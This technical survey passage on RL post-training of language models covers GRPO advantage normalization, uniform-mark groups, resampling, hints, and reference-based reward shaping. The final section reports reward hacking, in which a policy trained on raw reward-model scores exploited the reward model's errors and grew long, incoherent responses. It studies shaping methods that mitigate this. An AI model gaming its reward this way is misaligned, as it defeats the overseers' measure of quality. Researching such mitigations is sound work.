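Direct tests of the objection have given conflicting results. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's division by response length along with its division by standard deviation, so their results don't isolate the effect of removing the latter. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's and not dividing at all.

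*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested the division on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The division cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60, but a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it. The drop in the smaller model may come from a change in overall step size or ordinary variation between runs. Difficulty weighting is an unlikely cause, because most of this training used groups of four, where dividing 0/1 marks changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most 15%.

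For reward models, the more serious objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it amplifies noise. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, the error makes up 4% of the observed variance. If the true standard deviation is 0.05, it makes up 80%. Without division, the second prompt's advantages are less than a quarter the size of the first's, so its noise has less effect on the update. Division removes this protection by giving both prompts advantages of the same size.

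Verifier marks have some protection because the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is never below 0.33. A trainer can give reward-model scores a similar floor by adding a constant to the divisor. GRPO code usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but to reduce noise the constant must be comparable to a meaningful difference in score. A constant of 0.1 reduces the advantages of ±1.41 in the earlier example to ±0.09, but those of ±1.36 only to ±1.14.

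### Raising the variance of the scores

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, start from Razin and colleagues' theorem and propose adjusting the scores to have as much variance as possible. For $n$ responses in descending order of score, with probabilities $p_i$ under the policy, they choose new scores $z_i$ to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i p_i r_i,\quad z_i \ge z_{i+1},\quad m \le z_i \le M$$

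The constraints preserve the probability-weighted mean, never reverse the order of two responses, and keep every score between the reward model's limits $m$ and $M$. Problems of this type are hard in general, but here the best solution uses at most three values. The top responses get $M$, the bottom ones get $m$, and any in between share one middle value. An algorithm can find this solution in the time it takes to sort the scores.

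With limits of 0 and 1, four equally probable scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 become 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 after adjustment. The mean stays at 0.80, but the variance rises from 0.00005 to 0.12, a factor of 2,400.

The adjustment uses only the existing scores and the policy's probabilities, so it adds no information about which response is better. It also discards some, because the best response now ties with the two below it. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the lowest response's advantage goes from −0.01 to −0.6, which is a larger step based on the same small difference. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, as usual, the increase in scale disappears and only the pattern of advantages changes, from 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73.

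Yang and colleagues also prove that the adjustment raises the variance over all possible responses, as Razin and colleagues' theorem requires. But it changes the scores of only the sampled responses, which for long texts make up a tiny share of the total probability, so the guaranteed increase may also be tiny. Yang and colleagues report that their version of GRPO trains significantly more efficiently than the original. The changed pattern of advantages could explain this, as could larger steps if the implementation allows them.

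Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave a wider margin between the scores of good and bad responses. That could add information if the margins reflect real differences in quality. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the noise that any rescaling would amplify, but it doesn't change the reward variance.

### Choosing a divisor

With verifier marks and groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation matters less than the debate suggests. Ge and colleagues point out that it can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5. AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely absorbs any constant factor that all prompts share. The effect is larger in bigger groups, and the ratio can reach 4 in groups of 64. Dividing makes most sense when hard prompts are the priority and the policy sometimes solves them, while leaving it out makes sense when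 the goal is the average success rate.

Dividing by the batch standard deviation scales every prompt in the batch equally, so it controls the overall scale without favouring easy or hard prompts. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques, recommends subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. In its tests on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this worked better than dividing by the group standard deviation, but Ge and colleagues found the opposite with their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both comparisons used mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether either result holds for reward models.

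For reward-model scores, dividing by the batch standard deviation is still the safer default, because it preserves the difference between large and small gaps. If the two groups from the start of this section form a batch, their best responses get advantages of 1.92 and 0.03. This calculation subtracts each group's mean before computing the standard deviation. The standard deviation of the raw scores would include the prompt offsets, so the step size would vary with the mix of prompts in the batch.

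A batch divisor can also become too small. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on easy problems, the policy's results soon became nearly uniform, so the batch's standard deviation fell and dividing by it produced excessively large gradients. Removing the division made training more stable. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and removing the division made little difference.

A trainer who stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation also has to check other settings. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, in a group where only one response passes, this change shrinks the advantages nearly threefold with eight responses and up to about tenfold with 64 to 128. AdamW compensates for much of the shrinkage, but a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model becomes stronger relative to the reward.

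Each choice has its own warning signs in the training logs.

| Divisor | When to use it | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | Verifier marks with a priority on hard prompts, or reward-model scores with a floor on the divisor | The raw spread within groups falls while gradients stay large, and held-out quality stops improving |
| Batch standard deviation | Reward-model scores, or verifier marks of mixed difficulty | The batch's spread falls and gradients grow, or one group with extreme scores shrinks every other group's advantages |
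| None | A single grader with a stable scale and a tuned learning rate | The policy barely moves from its starting point when scores are close together, or drifts quickly after a change of grader |

*What Broke & Why* lists the standard deviation of rewards among the first things to check when a policy's output loses variety and then becomes erratic. The useful figure is the one before normalization, for each group as well as for the batch, because dividing by a group's own standard deviation gives the advantages in every mixed group a standard deviation of 1, however small the original differences were.

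## Groups in which every response gets the same mark

If every response in a group passes, or every one fails, each mark equals the group mean, so all the advantages are zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group adds nothing to the gradient of GRPO's reward term. If the run also penalizes drift from the starting model, the group's only effect is to pull the policy back toward that model. Reward-model scores almost never tie exactly, so this is mainly a problem with verifiers.

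### How common these groups are

For a prompt with success rate $p$, $G$ independent responses all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a zero-advantage group is therefore

$$D(p,G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this chance in per cent.

| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 0.8 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
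| 0.25 or 0.75 | 62.5 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 82.0 | 65.6 | 43.0 | 18.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 90.5 | 81.5 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 52.6 |

A small increase in the success rate $p$ on a hard prompt makes it much less likely that every response fails. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 responses, this probability drops from 18.5% at $p = 0.1$ to 2.8% at $p = 0.2$ and 0.3% at $p = 0.3$.

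Using a dataset's average success rate to estimate how many groups will get identical marks gives too low a figure. Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.95$ and half have $p = 0.05$. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives 12.5% with groups of four, but the actual figure is 81.5% for every prompt. The same holds for any mix of difficulties because $D$ is convex in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over prompts is never below its value at the average $p$.

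Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. Of the 800 groups in one run's log, 54.75% had only failing responses and 14.5% had only passing ones, so every response got the same mark in 69% of groups. The formula gives 32% at a success rate of 0.25, about where the model started.

The estimate that 90% of groups of two are uniform is probably too high. The estimated success rate was 0 for 57.5% of prompts and 1 for another 22.5%, with an average of 0.325 across all prompts. These numbers fit estimates made from two responses per prompt, with one pass on each of the remaining 20% of prompts. If so, 80% of the groups were uniform, and the extra 10 points come from putting these rough estimates back into the formula.

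### A fixed +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure

Nie and colleagues propose giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, instead of comparing each response with its group. This is the same as subtracting 1/2 from the raw mark and doubling the result. The update then pushes down the probability of every response in an all-fail group and pushes up the probability of every response in an all-pass group.

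They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps with each rule, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They compared against a group-mean baseline that also divides by the group's standard deviation. They call this baseline DrGRPO, although the original Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Rule | Group size | Runs | Mean accuracy | Range |
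|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 25.5 | |
| Group mean, divided | 4 | 7 | 28.4 | 26.5–30.6 |
| Fixed +1 and −1 | 4 | 7 | 73.8 | 64.6–90.1 |
| Group mean, divided | 8 | 7 | 81.7 | 80.9–82.2 |
| Fixed +1 and −1 | 8 | 5 | 85.8 | 82.6–93.6 |

With groups of four responses, the worst run using the fixed rule scored 34 points higher than the best run using the group mean. This is the strongest evidence so far that a reference point set independently of the policy can work better than one that tracks it.

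The explanation that Nie and colleagues offer starts from the all-fail groups. The average log-probability gradient of a failing response is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, and multiplying by −1 turns it into a push that raises $p$. Weighted by the chance of an all-fail group, the expected contribution is

$$(1-p)^G \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = (1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^G\big]$$

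The last bracket is the chance that at least one of $G$ responses passes. Subtracting the group mean throws this contribution away.

### How much of the gain comes from the uniform groups

Throwing it away does not bias the gradient, however. With a leave-one-out baseline and two responses, the only groups that count are those with one pass and one failure, which occur with probability $2p(1-p)$. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the average update from such a group is

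$$\frac12\left(\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{\nabla p}{2p(1-p)}$$

Multiplying the average update from a mixed group by the probability of drawing one gives exactly $\nabla p$, the true gradient. Mixed groups are rare on hard prompts, but their average update is larger relative to $\nabla p$, and the two effects cancel.

The expected update on a prompt is a multiple of $\nabla p$ under both the fixed rule and the group mean, with or without division. At $p = 0.25$ and $G = 4$, Nie and colleagues calculate a multiple of 2.0 for the fixed rule and 1.425 for the group mean with division. Groups in which every response gets the same mark supply only 0.44 of the fixed rule's 2.0, or 22%, but this share rises to 43% at $p = 0.05$.

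Dividing by the standard deviation is probably not the cause. With groups of four, the divided group mean's multiple stays between 1.40 and 1.50 at other success rates, so hard and easy prompts keep almost the same relative weight. The fixed rule's expected update is about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the divided group mean's and points in nearly the same direction. AdamW would cancel most of that difference in length.

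Nie and colleagues provide their own evidence against step size as the explanation. They tested a rule that divides a total of +1 among the passes in a group and −1 among the failures, but gives each response in an all-fail group only −1/4. Its expected update, with a multiple of 1.016, is shorter than the divided group mean's, yet the rule reached 45.9%.

That leaves noise as the main candidate. In the two-response policy from earlier, the minimum-variance baseline is $1-p$, and a fixed baseline of 1/2 lies halfway between it and the average mark $p$. For groups of four at $p = 0.25$, the leave-one-out update has the same average as the update with a baseline of 1/2 but six times its variance. This toy policy favors the fixed baseline because it has only one way to fail, so making a failure less likely always makes the pass more likely. A language model can fail in many ways, and making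 four failures less likely may mostly make other failures more likely.

The small number of groups per update probably made the noise worse. The log contains an average of four groups per optimiser step. If those were the whole batch, and each group independently had a 69% chance of being uniform, about 23% of the steps had no mixed group.

A second evaluation raises doubts about the size of the gain. When Nie and colleagues sampled responses to 200 of the test problems at temperature 1, the untrained model got 81.4% right, compared with 25.5% under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. One checkpoint trained with the divided group mean scored 85.3%, and one trained with the fixed rule scored 93.2%, so the gap was 8 points instead of 45. Greedy decoding alone should not lower accuracy by 56 points. The two evaluations may differ in their length limit or in how they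 extract the final answer, and much of the 45-point gain may come from learning to finish in time and in the expected format. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, which makes this explanation more plausible.

The jump from 28.4% to 81.7% with larger groups needs similar caution, because those runs also used a lower cap of 192 tokens and accumulated gradients over twice as many passes before each update. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the fixed rule with groups of eight did worse than the group mean, averaging 29.3% against 32.3% over three runs. Two of the fixed rule's runs scored below 24%.

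### Evidence against the fixed rule

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, had already compared REINFORCE, using the same fixed marks of +1 and −1, with GRPO. They used four responses per prompt and tuned each method separately. GRPO scored higher with both models. Its average on three mathematics benchmarks was 56.3% against 53.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 28.4% against 24.2% for Llama-3.2-3B.

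They then changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Discarding the all-fail groups improved training reward the most, while discarding only the all-pass groups did little. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing once the uniform groups were removed. A version that discards both kinds of uniform group and keeps +1 and −1 for the rest matched GRPO, with 56.4% and 28.5%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring all-fail groups, which Nie and colleagues want to use.

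One of their results doesn't fit that conclusion. Subtracting the group mean also gives every all-fail group an advantage of zero, but the version that changed only this got no better reward than plain REINFORCE and drifted further from the starting model. Ignoring all-fail groups therefore can't be enough by itself.

The two studies may disagree because their models failed in different ways. If most failures share a fault, such as running past a short length limit, making all of them less likely removes the fault and raises the success rate. Xiong and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, so more of their failures were probably mistakes in the mathematics, which have less in common. They also drew 1,024 prompts per iteration, enough for mixed groups to appear in every batch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Nie and colleagues also did not compare their rule with the most common remedy,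 replacing uniform groups with new ones.

### Larger groups

Sampling more responses per prompt makes uniform groups rarer, but if the total number of responses is fixed, it doesn't produce more groups with mixed marks. When the chance $p$ that a response passes is small, a group of $G$ responses has a chance of about $Gp$ of being mixed, so doubling $G$ doubles that chance but halves the number of prompts. With 1,024 responses at $p = 0.01$, groups of eight give 9.9 mixed groups on average and groups of 16 give 9.5. At $p = 0.25$, going from groups of four to groups of eight cuts the average from 174 to 115.

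Larger groups give a more accurate mean to use as the baseline in each mixed group. Raising $G$ while keeping the number of prompts fixed also produces more mixed groups, but requires proportionally more sampling.

### Discarding and resampling

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that fills each batch only with groups containing both passing and failing responses. The system samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards the prompts on which all or none pass, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch has 512 such groups. Without this step, the share of all-pass prompts rises as the policy improves, so fewer groups in each batch contribute to the gradient, and it becomes smaller and noisier.

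If a share $D$ of groups is uniform, filling the batch with non-uniform groups takes $1/(1-D)$ times as many prompts, or 3.25 times as many when $D$ is 69%. With a group-mean baseline, uniform groups add nothing to the update, so replacing them makes the expected update 3.25 times as long without changing its direction. Resampling therefore works like using a larger batch, whose size grows as uniform groups become more common.

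*DAPO* added its techniques one after another to GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B. The first four raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30% to 42%, and resampling, added last, raised it to 50%. This 8-point gain is the largest in the series, but *DAPO* measured it only with the other four techniques already in place.

The extra sampling added little time to the *DAPO* run. The responses in a batch are generated in parallel, so generation takes about as long as the longest ones, and the run reached the same accuracy in fewer steps. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns of the added computation, which matters more when the hardware is already fully used.

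Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared methods that all sampled the same total number of responses. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 46.6% with DAPO and 49.0% with plain GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. On three general reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 55.9% with DAPO and 51.5% with GRPO. Resampling therefore had no clear advantage on mathematics, the task used for training, when the number of responses was equal.

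Some of the waste is avoidable. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO discards uniform groups only after generating and marking their responses, whereas an earlier method, GRESO, uses results from previous passes through the data to predict which prompts will produce such groups and skips them. In the equal-budget comparison, GRESO averaged 46.9% on mathematics, about the same as resampling.

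### Hints on hard prompts

Resampling and prediction don't help with a prompt that the policy never solves, because no group will contain a pass. A hint can make such a prompt solvable during training. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write the hints. After an all-fail group, this model reads the question, one failed response and a reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The policy then answers the question eight times with each hint, and the best hinted group replaces the original one.

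A hint that gives away the key step produces passes without teaching the policy to find that step. To measure this, Xia and colleagues define a hint's reliance, $\rho$. For each correct response written with the hint, they subtract its log-probability without the hint from its log-probability with it, then average over those responses. They prove that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

where $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint and $p$ the rate without it. A hinted success rate of 0.5 and a reliance of 2 guarantee an unhinted rate of at least 0.068. The hint writer's reward is the chance of a mixed group at the observed $p_h$, reduced when reliance is high. In practice the method divides reliance by response length, so the bound motivates the reward without applying to the number it uses.

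The reward changed what the hints contained. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, the full method produced an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. Without the penalty on reliance, the method produced a 108-word hint that set up the equations. The longer hint raised the pass rate to 0.38, and the shorter one only to 0.13.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B scored 24.6% with learned hints and 21.9% with plain GRPO, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.2% with learned hints and 41.1% with GRPO. Without the penalty for relying on hints, Llama scored 23.7% and Qwen 42.7%. Each training step with learned hints took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, which had fewer all-fail groups. All methods trained for 500 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would have caught up given the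 same computing time.

### Carrying over past results

A trainer can also compare a uniform group with the policy's earlier record on the same prompt. Kim, Ryu and colleagues keep two running counts per prompt, $\alpha$ for passes and $\beta$ for failures, both starting at 1. Each time the prompt comes up and $S$ of its $G$ responses pass, the counts become

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + S, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + G - S$$

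The discount $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gives old results less weight as the policy changes. The estimated success rate is $\hat p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the estimated standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which is never zero because both counts stay positive. GRPO uses these estimates in place of the group's own mean and standard deviation. The method closely resembles Xu and Ding's running tracker, but it samples a whole group at each visit and includes the new marks in the estimate.

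Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and two of eight responses pass on the first visit, which gives a pass count of 2.5 and a fail count of 6.5. If all eight fail on the second visit, the counts become 1.25 and 11.25, the estimated success rate is 0.10, and each failure gets an advantage of −0.33. If all eight pass instead, the estimate is 0.74 and each pass gets an advantage of +0.59. On a prompt that the policy fails every time, each failure gets an advantage of −0.24 on the first visit, −0.14 on the second and −0.09 on the third, whereas the fixed rule would give −1 each time.

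The method needs no extra responses. On the six mathematics benchmarks, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 49.0% to 51.3% and a 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 26.6% to 30.0%. The gains on general reasoning were larger, about 8 and 10 points.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each model using results on the same mathematics benchmarks, which favours their method somewhat. Most other values also beat GRPO, but the smaller model scored slightly below GRPO with $\lambda = 1$, where nothing fades. The new estimates also change the advantages in mixed groups, so the uniform groups may account for only part of the gain.

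To check the estimates, they sampled 128 extra responses for a tenth of the prompts during a GRPO run of the smaller model. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and groups of up to 16 responses, the discounted estimate was closer than the group mean to the observed success rate.

### Finer rewards among equal marks

Two failed attempts can differ greatly in quality, especially when each takes dozens of steps. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to train agents that fix bugs in real software. After the tests have marked each attempt, the policy compares pairs of failed attempts at the same task. It sees the correct patch only while judging. It picks the attempt that made more useful progress and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong.

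A small Bradley-Terry fit turns these choices into one score per attempt. The method ignores scores near the average, rescales the rest to a number $q_i$ between −1 and 1, and adds $0.15\,q_i$ to the mark of each failed attempt. A failed attempt can therefore score at most 0.15, while a pass still scores 1. Ranking models trained for this purpose can also break such ties.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues used a leave-one-out baseline, which keeps the advantages in an all-fail group small compared with the advantage of 1 that a response gets when it is the only one in its group to pass. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would enlarge these small advantages, as it does when reward-model scores are nearly equal, and the policy's assessment of its own failed responses would then affect the update about as much as the test results.

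On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Qwen3-14B's accuracy after 400 steps was 34.7% with the extra reward and 32.1% without it. Random rewards of the same size gave no improvement at 270 steps, so the rankings carry information. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but the model with the extra reward reached 33.2% after 270 steps, higher than the model without it reached after 400. The gains are small given the variation of about one point between evaluation runs, though they appeared for both model sizes.

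The policy judges its own responses only moderately well. Its choices agreed with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, with an F1 score of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement), and agreement fell somewhat late in training.

Finer rewards become riskier when partial credit can outweigh the mark for the final answer. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check claims against source documents and write out its evidence and reasoning. With a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, the model made no progress in 350 steps of GRPO. A reward with five parts, mostly for evidence and reasoning, raised the F1 score of its verdicts from 64.9 to 69.0 (out of 100). Under this reward, a response with good reasoning and the wrong verdict gets about 0.63, while one with poor reasoning and the right verdict gets only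 0.28. If both appear in the same group, the update favours the response with the wrong verdict.

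## Scoring responses against stored reference responses

Before training starts, a trainer can create a reference point for reward-model scores by having the starting model answer each training prompt a few times and storing the reward model's scores for those answers. During training, the trainer compares each new response's score with the stored scores for its prompt, so the policy doesn't have to generate a group of responses at every step.

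Suppose the stored scores for a prompt are 0.8, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2, and a new response scores 2.0. Subtracting the mean of the stored scores, 1.5, gives 0.5. Another method subtracts each stored score from 2.0, applies the logistic function to each difference, and averages the results, which gives 0.62. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the chance that a judge prefers the new response to a randomly chosen stored one. The new response's quantile, the share of stored scores that it matches or beats, is 0.75. Adding 10 to every score for the prompt, including the new one, changes none of these three results, so all three methods remove any constant offset in a prompt's scores.

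The methods differ most in how they treat very high scores.

| New score | Minus the mean | Average sigmoid | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 1 |

### Subtracting the mean reference score

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a contrastive reward as a response's score minus the mean score of the reference responses. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on example responses, sampled up to five reference responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, and then trained that model with PPO on the contrastive rewards. The table compares the resulting models with models trained by ordinary PPO. The remaining comparisons were ties, apart from small errors in the published totals.

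| Task | Win / loss, GPT-4 and people | Win / loss, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 32.4 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 10.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 48.0 / 29.5 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Reddit summaries | 59.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 12.0 |
| Safety dataset | 36.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 17.6 |

Contrastive rewards won more often than they lost on every task. The two columns are not independent, because people judged only the pairs that GPT-4 rated as ties or judged differently when the order was swapped. The paper also gives a second figure for helpful dialogue, 58.0 against 35.0, which is probably a copying error because it is identical to the figure for a different comparison on summaries.

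On helpful dialogue, using more references raised the margin of wins over losses from 2.9 points with one reference to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. The earlier formula for the mean of other responses predicts a gain of this kind. At the start of training, when the policy and the starting model are the same, an advantage has the right sign 75% of the time with one reference, 83% with three and 87% with five. An unlucky set of stored references also harms training for longer than an unlucky fresh group, because the same error recurs every time the prompt comes up.

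When training starts, PPO's critic has not yet learned the prompt offsets. Subtracting the reference mean removes them from the first update onward, which probably explains part of the gain.

The rest may come from a change of scale. Shen and colleagues multiplied each contrastive reward by the running mean of the raw scores divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards. This factor depends on the raw scores' arbitrary zero point, which the subtraction was meant to remove. If the two means are 1.5 and 0.1, the factor is 15, but adding 10 to every raw score raises it to 115. If the raw scores averaged −15, the factor would be negative and would reverse the direction of training, so a fixed factor is safer.

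### A theorem that needs a special case

Shen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why contrastive rewards work. It assumes that the grader gives only marks of 0 and 1. Let $c_0$ be the chance that the grader marks a bad response 1, $c_1$ the chance that it marks a good one 0, and $p$ the chance that the policy's response is truly good. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[r - r_{\text{base}}] = (1-c_0-c_1)\,\Pr(r \neq r_{\text{base}})\,(2p-1)$$

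where $r$ is the new response's mark and $r_{\text{base}}$ the reference's. They conclude that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the grader is unreliable or good answers are rare.

The formula gives the wrong expected difference when both responses come from the same policy. The difference should be zero, since swapping the responses changes nothing. But with an error-free grader and $p = 0.9$, the two marks differ 18% of the time, and the formula gives $0.18 \times 0.8 = 0.144$.

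The error comes from a step in the proof which assumes that the two marks agree equally often whether the new response is good or bad. At $p = 0.9$, a good response agrees with an independent reference 90% of the time and a bad one only 10% of the time. The assumption holds if the reference gets a mark of 1 exactly half the time (or if the marks carry no information at all). For a starting model that is truly right with probability $q$, and a grader with the same error rates for both responses, the correct result is

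$$\mathbb{E}[r - r_{\text{base}}] = (1-c_0-c_1)(p-q)$$

This is zero when $p = q$, as it should be. The factor for grading errors remains, but raw marks shrink by the same factor, so the references don't cause the shrinkage. The factor $2p-1$, which was supposed to reduce the weight of hard prompts, no longer appears. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer contrastive rewards, and the support for them comes from the experiments and the removal of prompt offsets.

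### What subtraction leaves unchanged

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty resists drift. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a constant $c(x)$ from every score for a prompt multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{-c(x)/\beta}$, and the two factors cancel. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so contrastive rewards can only affect how training reaches it.

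In GRPO and leave-one-out, subtracting the mean score of the stored references doesn't change the update, because the group baseline already cancels any constant added to a prompt's scores.

The sigmoid and the quantile change the objective. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under raw scores multiplies the starting probability ratio of a response that scores 6.0 to one that scores 3.0 by about 20. The factor is 1.2 under the average sigmoid and 1 under the quantile. The difference remains after group centring. If the four new scores in the first table form one GRPO group, their advantages after division by the standard deviation are as follows.

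| New score | Raw, or minus the mean | Average sigmoid | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.07 | −1.40 | −1.63 |
| 2.0 | −0.53 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 6.0 | 1.60 | 1.29 | 0.82 |

With raw scores, the outlier at 6.0 raises the group mean so much that the response at 3.0 gets no positive advantage, even though it beats every reference. The sigmoid and the quantile limit the outlier's effect on the mean. This is useful if the 6.0 is a reward model error, but harmful if the response really is that good.

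### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation from a statement of what training should achieve. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The aim is a policy that writes the starting model's responses, but reweighted towards those likely to be good:

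$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\Pr(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Comparing this with the formula for the best policy shows that the reward must be the logarithm of the probability of being good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The reference score has to be subtracted inside the logistic function. Because that function is non-linear, the same gap between two scores changes its output by different amounts depending on where the scores lie. Without this centring, the effect of each gap would depend on the prompt's arbitrary offset.

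The transformation matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with 0.999. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish such responses, so training on raw scores would mostly reinforce its errors.

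The reward is roughly linear below the reference and flattens above it, so further improvement above the reference adds little reward. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". In the running example, a normal distribution fitted to the four stored scores has its 85th percentile at 2.12, and the new response gets $\log \sigma(2.0 - 2.12) = -0.75$.

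Logarithms also make it easier to combine two reward models, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of being helpful and a 0.9 chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's two raw scores add up to about the same total. If the two judgements are independent, the first response has a 0.81 chance of being both helpful and harmless, and the second has a chance of about 0.45. The summed log-sigmoid scores favour the first response.

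### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the average sigmoid itself as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m)\big)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are reference responses from the starting model. The sigmoid was chosen because it is bounded, so an extreme score can't produce an extreme target for PPO's critic, and because it is steepest where the two scores are equal. The policy starts at that point, so the reward rises quickly at first and levels off later.

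Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, using ten references per prompt. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and scored the trained model's answers on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
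| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

When trained on raw scores, the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. Its score kept rising while its responses became long or incoherent. Preference as Reward avoided this, but so did rescaling by the running minimum and maximum, which uses no references. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping the reward small and bounded rather than from comparing responses with references.

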